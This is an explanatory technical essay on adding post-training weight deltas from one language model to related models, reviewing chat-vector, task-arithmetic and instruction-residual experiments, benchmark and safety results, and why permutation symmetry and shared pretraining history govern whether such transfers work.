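# When Post-Training Changes Transfer Between Language Models, and What That Shows About Alignment

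## Base models, post-training and the difference between two checkpoints

Post-training turns a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. It does this by changing the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has both the original and the post-trained model can subtract the original numbers from the new ones. Since 2023 researchers have been adding this difference to other models that never had the training, to see whether those models become assistants too.

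In this literature, alignment means training a model to behave as its users and developers want. When simple addition transfers that behaviour between models, it suggests that alignment may be only a small, detachable adjustment to the original model. Testing this idea requires some vocabulary and a way to score a transfer.

### Weights, checkpoints and pretraining

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers, most of them arranged in large matrices. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces some measured error. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. Two checkpoints with the same architecture (the same layers in the same sizes) are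 lists of equal length, so one can be subtracted from the other.

Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that is useful here because the institute published the checkpoints from every stage. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-weight version, everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings.

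Continued pretraining gives an existing base model more next-token training, usually on text from a new language or subject. In *Chat Vector*, for example, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 on a further 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. Mid-training is a late stage of the same kind of training that a model's own developers run before they release the base model, on text picked to strengthen particular skills.

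Olmo 3's "base" checkpoint comes after mid-training, a stage whose 100 billion tokens deliberately include instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. During mid-training, the 7-billion-weight model's average score on a group of mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The base checkpoint therefore already has a good deal of what users might credit to post-training, and subtracting it from the post-trained checkpoint will miss that part.

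### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on pairs of prompts and good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text it predicts is now an assistant's answer. Dataset sizes vary widely. *LIMA* (2023) used 1,000 examples, while the reasoning version of Olmo 3 used more than two million.

Preference training uses comparisons instead of example answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, that drops the reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured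 against a frozen copy of the starting model, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the reward only when a program confirms that the answer is correct. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*, an open post-training recipe for Llama models. The program applies a fixed rule and uses no learned judgement, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what a model trained on. During RLVR, one process repeatedly generates attempts and another updates the weights from them. For Olmo 3, generating the attempts took most of the time and energy, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

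Developers commonly run these stages in order, starting each from the checkpoint the previous one produced, and the stages have different effects. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model in Ettinger and colleagues' report scored 83.9 after SFT, 80.6 after DPO, 89.0 after RL and 93.8 after further RL on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions about matters such as length and format. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed between 85 and 87 throughout.

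### LoRA

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, restricts the change. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns an addition to it in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with r far smaller than d or k. The rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions in it, is at most r. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a full update contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA update with r = 8 contains 65,536. In Hu and colleagues' largest case, OpenAI's GPT-3, LoRA shrank the file that stores one adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and ranks of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

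LoRA is based on the hypothesis that the weight changes a task needs have a low "intrinsic rank". Its success shows that a low-rank change can be sufficient for many tasks, but not that unrestricted training produces a low-rank change.

### The post-training delta

Write θ_base for the weights of a base model and θ_post for the weights of the same model after post-training. The post-training delta is the difference, position by position:

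Δ = θ_post − θ_base

Each stage of post-training starts from the previous stage's final weights, so the total post-training delta is exactly the sum of the SFT, DPO and RL deltas. When developers publish a checkpoint for every stage, as Lambert and colleagues did, researchers can study each stage separately.

The idea of adding and subtracting the differences between checkpoints comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned a model on a task, subtracted the pretrained weights, and called the result a task vector, τ. They then built new models with the rule θ_new = θ + λτ, where λ sets the strength and a negative λ should remove a behaviour. To test this, they trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model from OpenAI, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell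 from 4.8% to 0.8%, with only a slight loss on ordinary text prediction.

The same rule can vary the strength of post-training. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added the deltas of 18 open models back to their own bases at strengths from zero to one, then tested the mixtures on 21 language tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt. Every model scored best at less than full strength. Llama 3 8B did best at half strength, scoring 61.9 against 59.4 for its base and 58.3 for the fully post-trained version, but its win rate on a test of open-ended instructions dropped by almost 16 points.

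Ilharco and colleagues noted that the arithmetic needs models of identical architecture, and that all their experiments used models from the same pretrained starting point. Moving a post-training delta to a model with different base weights keeps the first condition but loosens the second.

The donor pair is the base model and post-trained model that supply the delta, and the recipient is the model that receives it. There are two ways to make the transfer.

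One method is to add Δ to the recipient's weights. This takes a single pass of addition, and the new model needs the same compute to run as the old one. Huang and colleagues call the delta a "chat vector" when it comes from a chat model. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, call it a "diff vector" and state the assumption that post-training changed the donor in roughly the way it would have changed the recipient. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, instead add an update learned on the base to the post-trained model, which already equals the base plus Δ.

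The other method changes the outputs and leaves all the weights alone. At each token, the donor's base and post-trained models both score the possible next tokens, and the method adds the difference between their scores to the recipient's scores before the recipient picks a token. The architectures can differ because no weights are added together, but the vocabularies must line up, and three models have to run instead of one. A difference of this kind also appears in preference training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the log-ratio between a preference-trained model's probabilities and its starting model's acts as a hidden reward function, which measures how much the training favours one response over another.

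The second model in a donor pair must also have been trained from the first. Altaf (2026) checked this in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. For seven published pairs of base and instruction-tuned models it was 0.99 or higher, so the delta is small beside the weights it changes. But the published SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B had a similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base. Its true parent was a mid-training checkpoint stored elsewhere, with a similarity of 0.995. Subtracting the wrong base would have produced a "delta" that did not correspond to any post-training, yet by one of Altaf's measures of structure it looked much like a genuine update.

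### Gap closed

A raw score after transfer is hard to read without knowing where the recipient started and where proper post-training would have taken it. Gap closed puts the three numbers together, for one benchmark at a time:

gap closed = (recipient with delta − recipient) ÷ (recipient post-trained directly − recipient)

In an invented example, a recipient scores 40 on a test, scores 60 with the delta added, and would have scored 65 after its own post-training. The delta has closed (60 − 40) ÷ (65 − 40) = 0.8 of the gap. Zero means no improvement, one means the delta worked as well as post-training, and a negative value normally means it lowered the score.

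The gap-closed ratio is unreliable when post-training barely changes a score. In Lin and colleagues' tests, post-training raised Llama 3.0 8B from 34.5 to 76.6 on IFEval but lowered it from 66.7 to 64.9 on MMLU. When post-training lowers the score, a delta that improved the recipient would get a negative ratio.

The choice of reference model can also be misleading. The base versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1 score almost the same on MATH, a set of competition problems, at 17.3 and 19.3, but their post-trained versions score 28.8 and 50.3. If the 3.0 delta transferred perfectly, it would add 11.5 points to the Llama 3.1 base, as it did to the 3.0 base. That would close only 37% of the 31-point gap between the 3.1 base and its post-trained version, and the shortfall would reflect a weaker donor. A fair comparison needs a version of the recipient trained with the donor's recipe, and often no such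 model exists.

### The claim and its three parts

The claim examined here is that successful transfer shows that alignment is a separable, low-dimensional and shallow adjustment to a base model. Its best-known precursor is the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA*, which holds that "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches the model which style of response to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined. Supporters have therefore argued from quite different facts, such as that alignment needs only a few examples, changes to only a few parameters, or a good prompt with no training at all.

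The effect of post-training is "separable" if it can be taken from one base model and added to another. Transfer experiments test this directly, but the strength of their evidence depends on how different the two bases are. Adding a delta (the post-trained weights minus the base weights) to its own base always reproduces the post-trained model exactly, however much post-training changed the weights, so it is no evidence of separability. Transfer to a recipient that differs only slightly from the donor's base is close to this trivial case.

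"Low-dimensional" means that the effect lies in few directions or few weights. Adding a delta doesn't test this, because it transfers the whole delta, however complicated. The delta can be measured directly, but the result depends on the measure. Altaf found that an SFT update to a small model had 97% of the maximum possible rank by a simple count of directions, while another measure, computed from the same numbers, showed it to be far more concentrated than random noise. An effect could also be low-dimensional but not separable, such as a LoRA update that worked only with the exact weights it was trained on.

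Calling post-training "shallow" can mean that it changes little of what pretraining built, or that its effects are easy to undo. A change can be shallow in one sense but not the other. The delta is small, but a small change in the weights can greatly change behaviour. In one of Altaf's tests, a random change of the same size as the post-training update cut a model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 60% to 5%. Evidence that post-training moves a model only a short distance, or along a few directions, therefore doesn't establish whether it is shallow in either sense.

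## What happens when a weight delta is added to a related model

Huang and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2023, on models that are now several generations old. They wanted an assistant for Traditional Chinese without repeating Llama 2 Chat's human-feedback training in Chinese. The recipient was Llama 2 13B after continued pretraining on Chinese text, and the donor pair was Meta's Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 13B Chat. This is one of the easier kinds of transfer because the recipient started from the donor's base model.

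### The chat vector in Traditional Chinese

The test of instruction following was the Vicuna benchmark, 80 open-ended questions translated into Chinese. GPT-4 marked each answer out of ten, counting its own answer as a ten. The recipient scored 7.03 with the delta, 6.13 with ordinary SFT on about 80,000 Chinese examples instead, and 7.37 with SFT and then the delta.

They also tried starting from Llama 2 Chat and then giving it the Chinese pretraining and SFT. That model scored 6.46. In a sample conversation, it forgot a phrase the user had asked it to remember, while the model with SFT and the delta recalled it. Further training seems to undo some of an assistant's post-training, and adding the delta at the end avoids this.

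Gap closed can't be computed from these scores because Huang and colleagues gave no Vicuna score for the 13B recipient before any post-training, and they could not train a proper reference model without Meta's human-feedback data. The SFT baseline had no preference training, so beating it is a modest achievement. The researchers acknowledged that they could not say whether the delta can fully replace human-feedback training, and that they had relied on automatic scoring.

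The safety results are more striking. GPT-3.5 judged answers to 200 prompts drawn from each of seven categories in a Chinese safety benchmark. The table shows the percentage it judged unsafe for each version of the Traditional Chinese model.

| Category | SFT only | Delta only | SFT, then delta | Llama 2 Chat, then Chinese training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 66.0 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |
| Unfairness and discrimination | 24.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
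| Crime | 37.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| Physical harm | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Mental health | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Privacy and property | 15.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Ethics | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Although the donor's safety training was not in Chinese, its delta sharply cut the unsafe rate in the categories where SFT alone did badly. In the other three categories, the model with only the delta was slightly worse than the SFT model. When prompts asked the models to play a role that would excuse harmful content, the model with only the delta still gave unsafe answers 23.0% of the time, compared with 46.6% for the SFT model.

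### Answers in the wrong language

Adding the delta also transferred the donor's tendency to answer in English. With only the delta added, the Traditional Chinese model answered 92.5% of the Vicuna questions in Chinese, but only 62.6% of the safety prompts. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on Chinese-LLaMA 13B, which another team had adapted to Chinese, and got 65.0% and 20.9%. That model's unsafe rate for insults was only 2.5%, so most of its safe answers were probably in English.

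Halving the delta fixed the language, with 99.9% of the safety answers now in Chinese, but the Vicuna score fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and the unsafe rate for insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. One multiplier scales the whole delta, so it could not reduce the English answers without also weakening the refusals. Doing Chinese SFT before adding the half-strength delta solved both problems, but it required some of the training that the delta was meant to replace. Every answer was then in Chinese, the Vicuna score was 7.89, and the unsafe rate for insults was 1.5%.

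The method worked with other models. The Traditional Chinese model scored 7.28 on Vicuna with the delta from Xwin and 6.85 with the delta from Tülu 2, two other Llama 2 chat models. A Korean version of Llama 2 scored 6.08 with Meta's delta, compared with 4.15 for a Korean model with SFT. For Breeze-7B, a Chinese model built on Mistral 7B, the researchers had to leave out the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors because the vocabularies differed in size. They also halved the delta. The resulting model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for the assistant that Breeze's developers had released.

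### Instruction residuals

In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) used the same subtraction to keep a model up to date, and called the delta an "instruction residual". They collected about two million news articles from December 2023 to September 2024 and separately trained the base Llama 3 8B and Meta's post-trained Instruct version on up to a billion tokens of them.

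With more training on news, the Instruct model's score on the strictest version of IFEval fell from 35.3 to 22.6 after a billion tokens. The updated base model scored 9.8, and adding the residual raised this to 37.5, slightly above the original Instruct model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the updated base model with the residual scored 73.2, compared with 68.0 for the Instruct model trained on news and 75.1 for the original Instruct model.

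Meta does not publish its instruction data, so no directly post-trained version of the updated base exists. With the original Instruct model as a stand-in, the residual closed about 109% of the gap on IFEval and 93% on GSM8K. Under a stricter rule for matching GSM8K answers, the updated base with the residual scored only 49.5, which closes 29% of the gap. The original Instruct model scored 75.0, and the Instruct model trained on the news scored 55.4. The large difference between the two GSM8K results suggests that the model with the residual often reached the right number without presenting it in the required form.

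A model can retain newly learned knowledge after a weight delta is added to it. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, trained Llama 3.1 on a single document about something it had never seen and then added a post-training delta. At the 8B and 70B sizes, both models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document correctly, while the ordinary Instruct models answered none correctly. Most general scores stayed close to those of the Instruct models, but the 8B model scored 56.5 rather than 67.9 on a tool-calling test and 60.4 rather than 69.5 on a programming test. These losses are notable because continued pretraining on one document is a very mild change.

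### Between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1

Lin and colleagues moved deltas between two successive releases, Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. They call moving a delta to a newer base "recycling" and moving one to an older base "backporting". Meta post-trained both releases, so each recipient has a proper reference model. The first table shows the Llama 3.1 8B base with the Llama 3.0 delta. ARC Challenge consists of school science questions, and GPQA of graduate-level ones.

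| Benchmark | 3.1 base | With 3.0 delta | 3.1 Instruct | Gap closed | Donor: 3.0 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 106% | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 78% | 81.1 |
| MATH | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 34% | 28.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80% | 82.4 |
| GPQA | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 114% | 31.5 |
| MMLU | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | −28% | 64.9 |

Simply adding the delta worked as well on instruction following as Meta's own post-training of the newer model. It closed about a third of the gap on MATH and made the recipient worse on MMLU. The second table shows the opposite transfer, with the Llama 3.1 delta added to the Llama 3.0 base.

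| Benchmark | 3.0 base | With 3.1 delta | 3.0 Instruct | Gap closed | Donor: 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 34.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 100% | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 82.8 | 81.1 | 107% | 86.5 |
| MATH | 17.3 | 44.7 | 28.8 | 238% | 50.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 79.7 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 122% | 83.8 |
| GPQA | 22.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 39% | 31.3 |
| MMLU | 66.7 | 70.0 | 64.9 | not meaningful | 72.9 |

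The 238% on MATH means the borrowed delta helped the Llama 3.0 base far more than its own post-training had. MMLU has no useful ratio because Llama 3.0's own post-training lowered that score.

The test set-up also affects these percentages. Cao and colleagues tested the same 8B transfer from 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the delta raised MMLU from 66.0 to 68.6, compared with 69.4 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. That closes 76% of the gap, whereas Lin and colleagues' scores give −28%. When the gap is only a few points, changing how the questions are put to the model can change the sign of the percentage.

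### What the delta carries

The donor's own scores, in the last column of the first table, explain most of the pattern. With the 3.0 delta, the Llama 3.1 base scored within 1.3 points of Llama 3.0 Instruct on five of the six benchmarks, and 6.7 points higher on IFEval. On MATH it scored 29.9, against the donor's 28.8. The loss on MMLU also transferred. Post-training had lowered Llama 3.0's score by 1.8 points, and its delta lowered Llama 3.1's by 1.7 points. The delta closed 34% of the MATH gap, close to the 37% that a perfect transfer from this weaker donor would have closed.

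The Llama 3.0 base scores 28.8 on MATH with its own delta and 44.7 with the 3.1 delta. If post-training only switched on a general assistant mode, two good deltas should give the same base similar scores, so a delta seems to carry the strengths and weaknesses of the particular training that produced it. The later post-training may have taught mathematics that the base lacked, or it may have drawn out ability that the earlier training missed. The scores are compatible with both explanations, but only the second fits the idea that alignment is superficial.

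Some of Lin and colleagues' other transfers show the same dependence on the donor. Tülu 3 is a post-trained version of the Llama 3.1 base. When they added its delta after SFT to Llama 3.0, the recipient scored 26.3 on MATH. With the total delta after SFT and DPO, it scored 38.1. The donors scored 31.6 and 42.4. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct. The recipient's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2, the same as the donor's. In Sinhala, the recipient already scored higher than the donor, and the addition lowered its score slightly, from 33.0 to 32.3.

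The delta might add the donor's improvement to whatever the recipient could already do, or it might bring the recipient to about the donor's final level. The Llama 3.0 and 3.1 8B bases have scores too close to distinguish these possibilities. Cao and colleagues favoured the first. They predicted each transferred score by adding the donor's gain to the recipient's base score, and these predictions explained over 99% of the variation across more than 500 metrics at each model size.

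That fit is less informative than it looks. In 17 of the 22 rows of their main comparison where both base scores are available, the two bases are within five points of each other, so both descriptions predict nearly the same result. In the other five rows the bases differ more:

| Benchmark and size | Donor base | Recipient base | Predicted by adding the gain | Donor post-trained | Actual result |
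|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 70B | 27.5 | 16.2 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| API-Bank (tool use), 70B | 37.9 | 13.3 | 60.6 | 85.2 | 82.9 |
| GPQA, 70B | 14.3 | 22.8 | 49.1 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| MGSM (multilingual mathematics), 70B | 9.4 | 18.3 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| IFEval, 8B | 40.0 | 32.3 | 58.5 | 66.2 | 72.3 |

In all of these rows, the donor's post-trained score predicted the recipient's score with the delta better than the recipient's base score did, probably because base-model scores on such tests are poor measures of ability. The Llama 3.1 70B base scored 1.3 on GSM8K without the delta and 92.3 with it, so the base was probably failing to answer in the expected form rather than failing at arithmetic. The delta supplied that form, and the resulting score then depended on the abilities of the two similar bases and on what else the donor's training had added.

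Cao and colleagues report that the 70B model with the transferred delta reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance on average. This figure compares raw scores rather than the share of the gap closed, and it obscures large shortfalls where Meta had improved its post-training most. On MATH, the 70B model scored 49.8, against 66.2 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. On API-Bank, the 8B model scored 51.9, against 82.1.

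In another experiment, Jindal and colleagues found almost no transfer when they exchanged deltas between the 1.5B versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5. Qwen 2's average score on 16 measures rose from 48.1 to 48.5 with the Qwen 2.5 delta, and Qwen 2.5's rose from 51.2 to 51.4 with the Qwen 2 delta. The models' own post-training had also added little, 1.6 points for Qwen 2 and 2.4 for Qwen 2.5, but the transferred deltas recovered only a fraction of that. The researchers attributed the weak transfer to model size. They had also assumed that successive releases in a family share an ancestor, which a shared name does not guarantee.

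### Later use

Recent projects have mainly used the delta as a starting point that takes little compute. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens of Cantonese and other Hong Kong text, then added the deltas from Alibaba's post-trained versions. On a Hong Kong benchmark, the 8B result scored 69.5, about 3% better than Alibaba's post-trained model. The larger model, which uses about three billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, scored 74.4, almost two points below Alibaba's version. Most of that loss came from English MMLU questions, where the model had trouble ending about 4% of its responses.

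The donor's reasoning language also transferred, as English had in the Llama 2 experiments. On a sample mathematics problem in Cantonese, the 8B recipient reasoned in Simplified Chinese, like its donor. Cheng and colleagues then trained the transferred models with SFT, DPO and RLVR to make them reason in Cantonese, which took nearly 1,500 GPU-hours for the larger model. The final version of that model reasons in Cantonese, unlike the version produced by addition alone, but its score of 73.2 is slightly lower.

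Several papers use related methods. In *Enemray*, Ahmed (2026) reversed the direction. He learned an update for Hassaniya Arabic on the base version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B, then added it at 0.7 strength to the post-trained model before SFT. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) applies the subtraction to models with reasoning training. *ReLoRA* (2026) examines reusing small task-specific LoRA updates after continued pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B. The old updates worked less well than they had on the original base, but better than no update.

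Interpolation is a different operation, although it also combines weights without training. If continued pretraining changed a base by C and post-training changed the same base by Δ, a point on the line between the two resulting models is

θ_base + (1 − α)C + αΔ

with α between zero and one. Each change is therefore at less than full strength, while adding the delta keeps both at full strength. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) describes mixtures of a clinical Llama model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The clinical model scored 0.22 on IFEval and the Instruct model 0.53. Several mixtures came close to the Instruct model, but none exceeded it.

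Teams with more data and compute still run post-training in full. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models for Southeast Asian languages, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. The team first pretrained the smaller model on another 150 billion tokens, almost 200 times as many as the Cantonese models had. It then trained both models on supervised examples and on feedback that a stronger teacher model gave on their responses. On a regional benchmark, the smaller model scored 51.6, compared with 46.1 for the Nemotron model it was built on, and the larger scored 63.4, compared with 49.3.

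## Why the two models must share a pretraining history

In the clearest successes so far, the recipient began as a copy of the donor's base model. Huang and colleagues' Chinese and Korean recipients, for example, were Llama 2 or Mistral 7B with further training. Adding a delta position by position makes sense only if each position has the same function in both models, which an identical architecture doesn't ensure.

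### A network and its twin

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the problem. Write relu(z) for the function that returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and take

f(x) = 2·relu(x) + 3·relu(−x)

The first hidden unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative inputs. Listed in that order, their input weights are 1 and −1, and their output weights are 2 and 3.

A twin network stores the same two units in the opposite order, so its input weights are −1 and 1 and its output weights are 3 and 2. It computes the same function, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. If fine-tuning the original raises its first output weight by 2, the delta is +2 in that position and zero everywhere else.

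| Network | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 |
| Original with delta | 4 | 3 |
| Twin | 2 | 3 |
| Twin with the same delta | 2 | 5 |

The delta strengthens the original's response to positive inputs, but the twin's first output weight belongs to the unit for negative inputs, so there the delta strengthens the wrong response. Someone who knew about the swap could get the intended function by moving the +2 to the twin's second output weight.

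This freedom to reorder hidden units is called permutation symmetry. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L orderings that all compute the same function. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, each of the 32 layers has 16,384 such units, so the number of orderings for a single layer has about 62,000 digits. Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights arrive at the same ordering.

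Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all language models, have further symmetries, which *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes in detail. Each layer has several attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the order of the heads is arbitrary too. Each head multiplies a query matrix Q by the transpose of a key matrix K. Replacing Q with QM and K with K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the product unchanged.

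The whole model also has a rotational symmetry. Every layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers, and rotating that list doesn't change the model's output if every layer's weights rotate to match. Unlike reordering, which only moves weights to different places, rotation makes each new weight a blend of many old ones. Some architectures restrict these symmetries.

A delta is therefore close to a random change when applied to an unrelated model, and Altaf's test showed how much damage a random change of that size can do.

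Fine-tuning avoids the problem because it takes small steps from weights whose hidden units are already arranged. Song and Zheng argue that pretraining in effect anchors each hidden unit to a role that later training preserves. Two models fine-tuned from one base therefore keep their units in matching positions without anyone having to align them.

### Loss barriers

Researchers test whether two sets of weights are compatible by walking in a straight line from one to the other and measuring the loss along the way. The points on the line are

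θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, for α between 0 and 1

and, writing L for the loss, the loss barrier is

barrier = max over α of L(θ(α)) − max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂))

Two models are linearly mode connected when this barrier is no larger than some small tolerance. The formula is from Song and Zheng, who subtract the larger of the two endpoint losses. Li and Shen subtract the average of the two, which gives a higher barrier whenever the losses differ.

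The two tiny networks above show that raw weights can be misleading. Averaging the networks' weights cancels the input weights 1 and −1 to zero, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input. Its mean squared error against f at x = 1 and x = −1 is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. Both original networks have zero loss, so there is a loss barrier of 6.5 between them even though they compute the same function.

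The loss is less likely to rise sharply between two models whose weights are close. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds some constant K, the loss at the midpoint can exceed the average of the endpoint losses by at most (K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two models. This is one reason models fine-tuned from the same base, which stay close together, usually mix well. Distant models may also be connected, so a large distance does not imply that two models will mix badly.

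The classic evidence that history matters comes from a 2020 study of image classifiers by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the data in a different random order. Copies made at the very start usually ended up with a barrier between them, but copies made after an early stretch of shared training ended up linearly connected, even though they had spent most of their training apart. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) describes a shared early path as one of the two usual routes to linear connectivity. The other is to align the models' symmetries after training.

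Two models post-trained from one base separate only after all of pretraining, far later than Frankle's copies did. Frankle's result therefore makes it plausible that the two models remain connected, but it concerns networks that continue learning the same task. It is weaker evidence for a recipient that has since trained on billions of tokens of another language.

### Aligning models that trained separately

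Li and Shen tried the other approach on pairs of language models that had been trained separately. They first rotated one model's internal coordinates and reordered its units and heads to make the two models as similar as possible, calculating these changes directly from the weights. They then used gradient descent to learn further rotations and similar transformations for both models that reduced the loss of random mixtures of the two. Each transformation changes only the coordinates in which a model's weights are written, not the model's behaviour. For the largest models, this took about a day on four GPUs.

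| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, original and deduplicated training data | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-6.9B, original and deduplicated training data | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| 1.8B models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the Pile | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B and its separately trained twin | 8.10 | 1.53 |

These barriers are differences in loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The losses are easier to interpret as perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain. The two Pythia-6.9B models each had a perplexity of about 13. The worst mixture of the two had a perplexity of 558 before alignment and 15.7 after it, so much of the barrier between separately trained models comes from the models using different coordinates.

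The first step, matching the weights directly, did little to lower the barrier by itself. The barrier fell only from 6.28 to 6.04 for Pythia-160M and rose from 4.99 to 5.65 for Pythia-410M. Most of the reduction came from the learned transformations, which Li and Shen trained on the same kind of text they used for the test. One-tenth of the way along the aligned path, the Pythia-6.9B mixture had a perplexity of 9.7, better than either original. The transformations cannot improve either model by itself, so the training had probably fitted the mixtures to WikiText.

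Other tests support this. On science questions from SciQ, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9%, the unaligned mixture 35.5% and the aligned mixture 64.4%. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, the scores were 56.7%, 29.1% and 37.2%. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText does not mean that a mixture keeps the original models' abilities.

In principle, the same alignment could translate a post-training delta. Each transformation multiplies weight matrices by other matrices, so it can also be applied to the difference between two checkpoints. But Li and Shen's experiments merged whole models and didn't test moving a delta, and the losses on SciQ and ARC-Easy suggest that the translation would be imprecise. The method also requires the two models to have the same dimensions and compatible tokenizers. For now, a shared pretraining run is a much more reliable way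 to put two models in the same coordinates.

### How far a shared start reaches

Starting from the same base does not guarantee that two models will stay compatible. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining copies of one checkpoint on different kinds of text, including mathematics, instructions, code and ordinary prose. They then linearly interpolated between pairs of the resulting models and tested each mixture on both models' subjects.

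The more pretraining the copies shared before they separated, the better their mixtures did. With a one-billion-weight model pretrained on 20 billion tokens, the mixtures did worse than a proportional blend of the two models' scores. At 400 billion tokens they roughly matched the blend, and at 4 trillion they did slightly better. Mixtures of models with 7 and 13 billion weights, pretrained on 4 and 5 trillion tokens respectively, did clearly better than the blend.

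Part of this may be because copies of the less-trained models shared a smaller fraction of their training. Most copies received another 20 billion tokens each after the split. The least-trained model had seen only that much text before the split, so half of each copy's training was separate. After 4 trillion shared tokens, the separate part was only 0.5%. This doesn't explain why the 7-billion-weight model mixed better than the smaller model with the same pretraining budget. Borodin and colleagues suspect that the explanation is the more complex structure that attention weights develop over long pretraining, but they haven't established this.

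Their results come only from models with the OLMo 2 architecture, and even the best mixtures did worse than a single model trained on both kinds of data together. They warn that this may limit methods that simply add weight changes.

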